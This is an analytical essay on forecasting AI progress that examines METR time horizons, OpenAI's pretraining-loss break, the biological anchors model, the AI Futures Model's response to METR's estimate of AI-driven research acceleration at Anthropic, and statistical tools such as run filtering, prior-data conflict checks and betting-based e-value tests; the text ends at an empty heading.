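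Part of the apparent speed-up may come from the time-horizon scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading systems crossed that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, so their rapid growth in that period is weak evidence of faster progress. Growth from one hour to 12 or more since then is stronger evidence, because difficulty rises close to linearly on that part of the logarithmic scale.

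A break in the industry's trend can also come from a single company. In a late 2026 comment on LessWrong (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*), nostalgebraist argued that the 2024 break in the ECI came mainly from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models had a similar break in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, perhaps because they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. METR instead attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI's help with research, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). These explanations lead to different forecasts, because AI's help with research could keep growing, while a company can adopt a training method only once. A change-point model can estimate when the break happened, but it doesn't distinguish between the explanations.

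### The break in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to the data and found the bend in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year before the bend and 0.156 per year after it, or 7.1 times as fast.

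The sevenfold ratio may not mean that AI progress is now seven times faster, because it depends heavily on how slow the earlier period was. If log-perplexity had fallen twice as fast before the break, the same recent pace would have given a ratio of 3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training.

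In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests an explanation for both periods: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep section reflects OpenAI catching up, and the slope should become shallower once it has. This hypothesis can be tested on the next few models, and gw reasonably complains that METR's analysis should have included it.

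Measurement problems might also explain some of the break. OpenAI used a small set of unseen text, and the way its models split text into tokens changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely.

Broader measures did not show a matching jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers offered a hypothesis for this on December 5. Models may differ in how much they gain from producing a long answer, and log-perplexity does not measure that. Anthropic had published its own loss curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it leaves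 out reinforcement learning entirely.

The loss data are therefore strong evidence against any model in which pretraining improves at a constant rate, but much weaker evidence against a model of overall capability, unless that model predicts how overall capability is related to pretraining.

### A plateau that fitted the same data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fitted a plateau as well as they fitted exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems, the latest from November 2025. The inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was June 6, 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

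That comparison favours the S-curve more than it should. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, so the few largest horizons dominate the total, whereas METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and both errors were measured on the data used to fit the curves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't rigorous and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a careful forecast.

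Later data rule out the simple S-curve, which levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR's estimates on either side of the June 2025 inflection point were 94 minutes in April and 138 minutes in August, which implies a ceiling of roughly three to five hours. The following February, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of the interval, 5.3 hours, was above that ceiling. The 27 hours measured in November came from harder tasks.

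The second model multiplies two S-curves, one for basic capability and one for reasoning, with reasoning growing fastest around June 6, 2026. The idea is that successive technologies can look like a single exponential because each takes over as the last one levels off. If no new one arrives, growth stops. The model's projections stay close to those of METR's exponential until about July 2026, so only later data can distinguish the two models.

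METR's November results don't suggest a plateau, although its 3.6-month doubling time also covers months before July. A forecaster who compared only the old exponential with the plateau would have been choosing between two models that were too slow even before they diverged. Doubling every seven months from the 173 minutes METR estimated for the best system in the data set gives about six hours by July 2026, half of what METR had estimated in February.

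The second model can be tested only if its supporters state beforehand how many breakthroughs they expect. Ge and colleagues say that their plateau depends on there being no further breakthroughs, so supporters could reply that another one arrived and add a third S-curve. If they can add a curve after every new result, no result can count against the model.

### Why several misses can count as one

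Two of Todd's five results fell outside his intervals. If the outcomes were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do at least this badly 26% of the time if these were 80% intervals, and 8% of the time if they were 90% intervals. The number of misses is therefore weak evidence that anything was wrong, and the size of the FrontierMath miss is much more informative.

The outcomes weren't independent. Training that rewards correct answers works best where a computer can check the answer, so it improved AI systems' mathematics and programming together. Suppose a slow-progress model gave AI a 10% chance of scoring as high as it did on each of two benchmarks, and a fast-progress model gave it an 80% chance on each. If the two results were independent, they would favour the fast-progress model by 64 to 1. If a single improvement in training decided both, the second result would add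 nothing, and they would favour it by only 8 to 1.

In between, a forecaster can estimate how many independent results a set is worth. When every pair among $n$ results has the same correlation $\rho$, their average is as informative as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent results. With a correlation of 0.5, five results are worth 1.7 and twenty are worth 1.9. Adding more benchmarks can never bring the total above 2.

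The number of people who were wrong matters even less. The 1,000 researchers in the 2024 survey were forecasting a single event, and they had read much of the same research. Their shared error therefore counts as one failed forecast, though it shows that the view was common in the field.

Forecast errors with different causes provide more independent evidence about a model. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe a survey of forecasts for 2025 in which respondents overestimated the top score on SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88% against an actual 81%, and underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two. One wrong belief about the general speed of AI progress is unlikely to explain both errors. Work that needs judgement could provide another independent test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked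 AI systems to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A model that predicted the mathematics results correctly could still greatly overestimate the speed of progress in research that can't be scored automatically.

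## Two timeline models that missed, and how they were repaired

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model and the AI Futures Model both predicted slower progress than people later measured. Correcting two inputs to the biological anchors model brings its forecast close to current ones. The AI Futures Model's forecast proved too slow in November 2026, less than three months after its authors had updated it. In response, they kept only the simulations that matched the new evidence and also asked what was wrong with the model.

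### How biological anchors gives a date

Cotra's anchors give a wide probability distribution for the computation needed to train a transformative AI. To estimate when a developer could afford it, she forecasts how much a developer will spend on one training run, how much computation a dollar will buy, and how much algorithmic progress will reduce the computation needed for a given result.

Spending multiplied by computation per dollar gives the size of the largest training run, or real compute. An algorithm that needs half as much computation is worth as much as a doubling of real compute, so the model multiplies the two into one quantity, effective compute. If effective compute grows by a constant factor $g$ each year, and a transformative AI needs $R$ times as much as the largest run today, the wait in years is

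$$T = \frac{\log R}{\log g}$$

Repeating this for every possible requirement turns probabilities of requirements into probabilities of dates. Cotra's median was in the 2050s.

In this formula, an error in $g$ matters more than an error in the requirement. If $g$ is 3.6, a requirement ten times too high delays the date by only 1.8 years, while an error in $g$ scales the whole wait. The wait is long because GPT-3, the most advanced system of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and the post-mortem on Astral Codex Ten puts the remaining distance at about twelve orders of magnitude.

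### What the post-mortem found

In 2025, John Crox compared the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson had assumed with figures from Epoch AI, according to Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year. Cotra had assumed about 3.6-fold, as had Davidson in a 2023 successor to her model. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

Real compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, coincidentally the same as the forecast for effective compute, and better algorithms multiplied that growth by another 3.0. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and hardware prices, though they ignored the possibility that developers could train for longer. Their main mistake was to assume that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they actually improved by 200%.

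A simplified calculation separates the two errors. It starts in 2020, fixes the requirement at twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3 and keeps growth constant. Dividing total annual growth of 3.6-fold by an annual algorithmic gain of 1.3-fold implies that the forecasters expected real compute to grow 2.77-fold a year.

| Inputs | Algorithms, per year | Real compute, per year | Effective compute, per year | Date reached |
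|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 1.3 | 2.77 | 3.6 | 2042 |
| Real compute corrected | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 2038 |
| Algorithms corrected | 3.0 | 2.77 | 8.3 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 3.0 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 2032 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone removes most of the error. Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's full model and got 2030 instead of 2043. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) likewise gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s for an updated version of Davidson's model. Alexander says that 2030 matches what people in the field now expect. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but people have tested only the repaired model's growth in effective compute, and nobody knows yet whether its estimate of the compute required is right.

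### A wrong number, a fixed number or a wrong model?

Cotra took her figure for algorithms mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. Another source suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than the AlexNet study because researchers could work directly on narrow benchmarks like that one, but not yet on a transformative AI. Her figure of 30% a year implies a halving every 32 months, while the actual rate was a halving every seven or eight months. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

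Alexander attributes the miss to a wrong parameter, and the table supports him. He also relays a different criticism from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who had written that the model was overconfident because it treated inputs such as algorithmic efficiency as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time". With fixed values, no amount of data could have moved the model from 3.6 to 10.7, so someone had to change the number by hand. Alexander also notes that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median.

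Hobbhahn is right about the overconfidence, but a distribution would have solved the problem only if it had been wide enough. If Cotra had spread her probability over halving times of 13 to 36 months, the full range her sources suggested, the actual rate would still have been outside the range. The fast end is a gain of 1.9-fold a year, which gives 2037 in the simplified calculation.

Using a single rate was also a problem. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude depending on the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and most of the simple improvements had already been made, while the most advanced systems still had much room to improve. A better estimate from the AlexNet data would not have helped much, because the forecast needed the rate for a different kind of task.

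Alexander discusses two other critics who saw a deeper fault in the model. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors and expected a new paradigm that no measure of algorithmic progress could capture. Alexander argues that no such shift had happened by 2026. He does not count the reasoning models introduced in 2024, because he thinks that change was too small to explain a twenty-year error. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something faster first. That argument does not depend on which method succeeds. It gave a reason to expect earlier dates, which Cotra did not account for in the probability she set aside for models she hadn't listed.

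Nostalgebraist complained that the model looked complicated but mostly restated an assumption that Moore's Law, the steady fall in the price of computation, would continue. Alexander thinks this was wrong about Moore's Law but right that the answer depended on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist had also mentioned in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers. The anchors drew much more criticism but mattered less. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours to days, barely changes the result.

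On the evidence up to 2025, the model's structure held up, but one input was badly wrong. The structure also left out an important factor, AI speeding up AI research. Davidson's 2023 model added this by splitting research into tasks and letting AI take over more of them as effective compute grows. That moved the median from 2053 to 2043, nearly as large a change as correcting the inputs. Alexander wrote in his post-mortem that this feedback had barely begun to have effects. In November 2026, METR estimated that it had begun to have effects at Anthropic.

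### The AI Futures Model before November 2026

The AI Futures Model simulates that feedback in more detail. The December 2025 version extrapolates the time horizon to estimate when an AI could replace all of a leading company's programmers, a milestone called the automated coder. It then tracks research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and needs no human colleagues. The model's makers run the simulation many times with parameter values drawn from distributions. They say that data support only some of these values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

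Its predecessor, the model behind the AI 2027 scenario, drew heavy criticism. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal objected that the model's makers had presented the scenario as a forecast based on rigorous modelling, with five research appendices and published code. Much of the dispute was about a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at one minute or ten hours. Other critics said that the model expressed its makers' belief in a coming intelligence explosion and would not persuade anyone who did not already share it.

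Results in 2025 also seemed to count against AI 2027's curve, which reached four hours by the end of that year. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, and another user replied that this was strong evidence against the curve. Part of the gap came from an error in the published curve, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later described.

The model's makers discussed the criticisms with titotal and continued to defend a faster-than-exponential trend in principle. The choice of trend matters a lot, since with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, a plain exponential moved the forecast for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) lists this disagreement and uncertainty about which horizon would be long enough among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, which concedes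 a good part of the case against the original model.

The December 2025 revision moved the forecast for full coding automation three to five years later. The five-year comparison, which uses Eli Lifland's median parameters, breaks down roughly as follows:

- About two years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automatic.
- New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon, added about one year.
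- Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added another.
- Treating the computation used for experiments as a separate input to research added the last.

The two-year item included mistakes in the old model. One was an implicit assumption that if AI doubled research speed, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever, even though each further improvement is harder to find. Another was a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help between 2025 and full automation. The makers said that better modelling had changed their views more than new data had. They rebuilt the model because they had found faults in it, before any single observation made that necessary.

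Lifland then moved his own median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the old model's forecast, and by December that adjustment looked right. Kokotajlo also added a year. Both assumed that the faults they hadn't found would make the model forecast progress that was too fast, as the faults they had found did.

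The dates moved earlier again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80% time horizon that an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. METR's data provide direct evidence about the doubling time, but lowering the required horizon was a judgement, because no measurement yet shows what horizon is enough.

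In August the team added two other ways to date the automated coder, from AI company revenue and from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version of the uplift method takes the current uplift $u_0$, the uplift $u_1$ of an automated coder, and the doubling time $d$ of the uplift minus one:

$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{u_1-1}{u_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. These estimates put the automated coder 21 months away, in May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates in the full model, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The final medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

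### METR's estimate

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true speedup had been 1.3 times or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

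The main published measurement is growth in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so the interval understates the uncertainty. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

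dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that the same points also fit a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz agrees that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, but argues that the unreleased ones rule out a jump with no change in slope. dprkay also accepts that the slope changed. It is still unclear how much of the doubling came from a change in pace and how much from a one-time jump.

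Readers can't settle this from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause. She now works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version. There is some reason to trust METR, since Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses. But outsiders have to take the 80% figure, which METR itself calls a guess, largely on METR's word.

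### How surprising was it?

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated METR's finding into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Raising METR's doubling to the power 0.8 gives about the same result ($2^{0.8} = 1.74$), and converts METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into roughly 1.2 to 2.4. Under Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the team's, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November had been less than 4%.

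That figure of 4% is a tail probability for the true speed-up, but METR's number is an uncertain estimate of it. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster's distribution for the speed-up has a median of 1.3 and puts 4% above 1.7. Suppose also that the 90% interval around METR's estimate of 1.7 runs from 1.2 to 2.4, and that both distributions are bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The chance of an estimate of 1.7 or more is then about 15%, and after seeing an estimate of 1.7 the forecaster's median should rise to about 1.4. METR's finding is still evidence of faster progress than the model expected, but it is much weaker evidence that the model is broken than a 4% probability would be.

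According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5.

The August forecast may have been wrong about the state of AI when it was made. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. If so, the forecasting model needed a more accurate starting point as well as a faster trend.

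### Keeping the runs that match

At first, the team left the model and its parameter distributions unchanged and discarded the simulated runs that didn't match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In the remaining runs, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given that milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

This filtering is a crude form of Bayes' rule in which runs that match get a likelihood of one and all others get zero. Among 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 would have a speed-up of 1.7 or more, and fewer still would be close to 1.7. The new forecast therefore depends on combinations of parameters that the team had considered unlikely, and people usually choose the tails of a distribution less carefully than its middle.

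Lifland and colleagues compared the result with several simpler methods.

| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on November | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of AI's research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
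| Exponential extrapolation of the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

A toy model by Davidson also gives 2027, if software improvements alone can keep AI progress accelerating. These dates are less independent than they look, because most of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's accounts of its own work. Three methods had also agreed in August.

The filtered model gives an earlier date than the straight line for research taste, partly because it includes further automation and partly because AI's research taste in September 2026 is usually higher in the filtered runs. In the median case, it already equals that of a median human researcher. The filter selected this figure, which nobody had entered as an observation, because good taste is one of the ways to reach a speed-up of 1.7 in this model.

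People can therefore check this claim separately, and AI systems have designed useless evaluations for METR, which is some evidence against it. Designing evaluations is only a small part of research, but if AI's taste is well below a median researcher's, the speed-up must have another source and the February date is too early.

### The May data point

The team then also required the runs to match a second estimate, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the forecast later, because most of the runs that matched the November figure had the speed-up rising more steeply than the May estimate implies. The November figure alone fixes the size of the speed-up but only loosely constrains how fast it is rising.

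Three invented paths show the effect. Each has a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, and the speed-up minus one grows exponentially.

| Speed-up in May | Doubling time of the speed-up minus one | Tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.6 months | May 2027 |
| 1.2 | 3.3 months | November 2027 |
| 1.4 | 7.4 months | Early 2029 |

Filtering on November alone keeps all three paths. If the model's prior makes large speed-ups in May very improbable, most of the surviving runs will resemble the first path, and the forecast will be early because of the prior, not METR's measurements. Filtering on the May estimate as well greatly reduces the prior's influence on the forecast. But that estimate is uncertain, and the difference between 1.2 and 1.4 moves the date by more than a year.

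Earlier data can also test the filtered model. Before using the May figure as a second filter, a forecaster can check what share of the runs that match November had a speed-up of 1.2 or more in May. If few did, the model usually reproduces the November level only by getting the path to it wrong.

### When filtering misleads

Filtering works well if the estimate is accurate, the true cause of the surprise is in the model, and plenty of runs match. None of these is certain here. Requiring a match to 1.7 treats METR's estimate as exact, but by the team's conversion it could be 1.2 or 2.4. A forecaster can fix that by weighting each run by how well it fits, instead of keeping or discarding it.

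A cause missing from the model is harder to correct for. Suppose that much of the doubling was a single jump with Mythos. The model has no such jumps, so the runs that match are ones in which AI's help with research was strong and growing. Filtering would therefore produce a forecast in which a one-time gain compounds through feedback. The team removed the part of the acceleration that METR did not credit to AI, but that correction depends on the 80% figure being accurate.

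Filtering runs by an observation can also change estimates that the observation doesn't bear on directly. In 17% of all runs of the December 2025 version, research taste alone would make each doubling of AI's research speed-up take less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before, once AI did all the research. Among runs in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027, the share was 35%, so early coding automation seemed to be evidence for a fast intelligence explosion. Some of this link came from parameters that affect progress both before and after coding is automated, and some came from correlations that the modelers had built in between progress in coding and progress in taste. Kokotajlo said at the time that he wasn't sure the link between early dates and fast takeoffs was right.

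Keeping only the simulation runs that match the observed speed-up hides how poorly the model predicted it, as any posterior can. Even if the August settings had given the speed-up a one-in-a-million chance, a large enough simulation would have produced some matching runs, and their median could have looked precise.

### Asking why the model was wrong

Second, the team looked for the fault. They considered both different parameter values and changes to the model's structure, but described the analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. A useful way to search, from Davidson's (2026) *Updates from METR report*, is to follow the feedback loop one link at a time. More capable AI supplies more research labour, which raises total research effort, which produces more capable AI.

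He changed his mind most about the first link, since a moderate rise in capability seems to have produced a large rise in useful labour. He changed his mind only a little about the second. A doubled pace is hard to reconcile with the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would block any large gain from extra labour, but the shortage could still limit progress later. On the third, he thinks reinforcement learning made progress somewhat easier. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration would need to revise this link more, because something else would have to explain the faster progress.

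Cotra estimates how strong the first link would have to be. Capability depends on algorithms and training compute, so if algorithms alone caused the doubling, they must be improving more than twice as fast. She uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and experiments. If algorithms improve in proportion to labour raised to the power $a$, a speed-up of $s$ requires

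$$L = s^{1/a}$$

times as much labour. Cotra sets $a$ at one half, which gives four to nine times. She then raises this to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about twelve.

In August, Kokotajlo estimated a coding uplift of 2, and the uplift for research as a whole should be lower. At his assumed growth rate, the coding uplift would have reached only about 2.5 by November. If Cotra is roughly right, the largest error was therefore in his starting value. With an uplift of 10 in November 2026 and his other two numbers unchanged, the simple formula above gives an automated coder in April 2027 instead of May 2028.

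But the tenfold figure depends on $a$. If $a$ is 0.7, so that labour matters more and experiments less, the same acceleration needs only about three to five times the labour before the adjustment for easy ideas. METR's estimate is consistent with both a very large uplift held back by scarce computing power and a smaller one with little holding it back, so the filter keeps some runs of each kind, in proportions that the August priors determine. A direct measurement of uplift would separate them, and would help the model more than another estimate of the overall pace. Staff surveys are a poor substitute. METR's study of programmers, which it thought biased downwards, found uplifts of only 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic's April survey averaged 4.

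In the December 2025 revision, the makers decided that they had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, and in November 2026 they found that they had underestimated it. By their calculation, the 1.7-fold speed-up is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The old model was still flawed, because it ignored diminishing returns and had a bug. Those errors may have offset another one that the rebuild left in place, such as too low an estimate of how useful AI is to researchers.

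By November, all the team's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming companies do not deliberately slow down. The next estimates of the speed-up will help show which repair was better. If the speed-up keeps growing as it did between May and November, it will reach about 3.5-fold by May 2027, but if most of the change came from one unusually good model, it will stay much closer to 1.7-fold.

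## Deciding whether to reweight, widen or discard a model

The AI Futures team responded to METR's estimate by keeping the simulation runs that matched it, and then looked for errors in the model's parameter values and structure. Any forecaster has similar options after a surprise. Reweighting uses Bayes' rule to shift probability among the parameter values the model already allows. Widening gives more probability to values the prior had nearly or completely ruled out. Replacing the model means dropping its structure, such as the assumption of a constant doubling time.

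### Finding the part that failed

If the data are surprising under every parameter value, the problem is in the model's structure, according to *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019). If some value fits well but had little prior probability, the problem is in the prior. As Mayo does, *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) recommends testing the structure first, since "it makes no sense to check a prior if the model fails".

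Suppose the forecaster who listed doubling times of 6, 7 and 8 months now has four readings, each with a measurement error of half a month. If the doubling time is constant, the readings should scatter around their average by about half a month, whatever its value. The forecaster can therefore use the scatter to test the model's assumption that the doubling time is constant, and the average to test the prior over 6, 7 and 8 months.

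| Readings in order, in months | Average | Chance of this much scatter if the pace is constant | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4, 5.7, 6.9, 6.2 | 6.3 | 40% | Reweight |
| 3.4, 3.6, 3.9, 3.5 | 3.6 | 91% | Widen |
| 8.0, 6.0, 4.5, 3.4 | 5.5 | Under 1 in a billion | Replace |

The size of the miss alone is a poor guide to whether to widen or discard a model. An average of 3.6 months is far below anything on the list, but a constant doubling time of 3.6 months fits those readings well, so the forecaster needs only a wider prior. An average of 5.5 months is only half a month below the lowest value on the list, and an average that low or lower would occur about 2% of the time if the true value were 6. A forecaster who looked only at the average might widen the prior slightly and overlook the acceleration.

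The pattern of the misses also matters. A steady drift in one direction suggests that the model has the wrong trend. A larger measurement error could explain scattered readings, but by chance four readings would each be lower than the one before only one time in 24. Misses on both sides suggest that the intervals are too narrow. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for 90% intervals on AI progress, and on one question about competitive programming, no outcome could fall within more than half of their intervals, so those forecasters needed wider intervals however AI progressed.

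A miss in one area may have a local cause. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. These results give little reason to replace a general model of AI progress.

When the prior is at fault, *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) suggests switching to a less informative one, unless there is clearly enough data to overwhelm the original. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) points out that even then, the conflict shows that something went wrong when people chose the prior, so other inputs chosen the same way are also suspect.

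Replacing a model's structure is easiest when a rival model predicted the results in advance, because the forecaster can switch to the rival. Otherwise the forecaster has to build a new model and, until it is ready, rely more on the probability reserved for unlisted models.

### Betting against a model

Forecasters look at results on AI progress as they arrive, but an ordinary test with a 5% threshold assumes that they look once, at a sample whose size they fixed beforehand. Someone who repeats the test after every result and stops at the first failure will reject correct models much more often than 5% of the time. This habit is common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance.

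Shafer (2021), in *Testing by betting*, proposes testing a forecast by betting against it. Before each result, a sceptic buys a bet priced at its expected payoff under the forecast. If the forecast is correct, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a sceptic who multiplies the original stake many times has evidence that the forecast is wrong. Shafer suggests that multiplying the stake by five might deserve attention and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

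The factor by which a bet multiplies the stake is an example of an e-value. As Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019) define it in *Safe Testing*, an e-value is the value of any quantity $E$ that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true:

$$\mathbb{E}_P(E) \le 1$$

Suppose a timeline model gives a probability distribution for each new result, and a sceptic divides it into five ranges with a 20% chance each. The top range covers the fastest progress. A fair bet on any range pays five times the money placed on it. A sceptic who thinks the model underestimates the pace of progress puts half the stake on the top range and an eighth on each of the others.

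If the result lands in the top fifth, the stake grows to $5 \times 1/2 = 2.5$ times its size. Otherwise it shrinks to $5 \times 1/8 = 0.625$ times. If the model is right, the average factor is $0.2 \times 2.5 + 0.8 \times 0.625 = 1$, so the bet is fair. Four top-fifth results in a row turn a stake of 1 into about 39. Adding one ordinary result to those four only delays the sceptic, whose stake still reaches about 24.

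### Ville's inequality

The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a sceptic betting against a correct model is unlikely ever to become rich. If $M_t$ is the stake after $t$ results, starting from 1, then for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\left(\sup_t M_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the betting goes on, so the forecaster can check the stake after every result and reject the model as soon as it reaches 20.

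*Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) sketches the proof. If the sceptic stops betting once the stake reaches 20, the average stake over many repetitions of the game is still at most 1, because the bets are fair. If more than 5% of those games reached 20, they alone would bring the average above 1.

For the bet on fifths, the actual chance is lower, about 3.7%, because the stake usually jumps past 20, for example from 15.6 to 39. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña and Lv, 2026) gives a formula for this gap. A forecaster could use it to set a slightly lower threshold.

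A test that lets the forecaster keep checking new results needs stronger evidence to reject the model. If the forecaster had fixed the sample at four results, three in the top fifth would have been enough to reject the model at the 5% level, since a correct model produces three or more only 2.7% of the time. With the same results, the sceptic's stake would be only 9.8, which is not enough to reject the model. *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"* (Bon, 2024) also lists the need for more extreme data among the properties of e-values.

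### Choosing the bet

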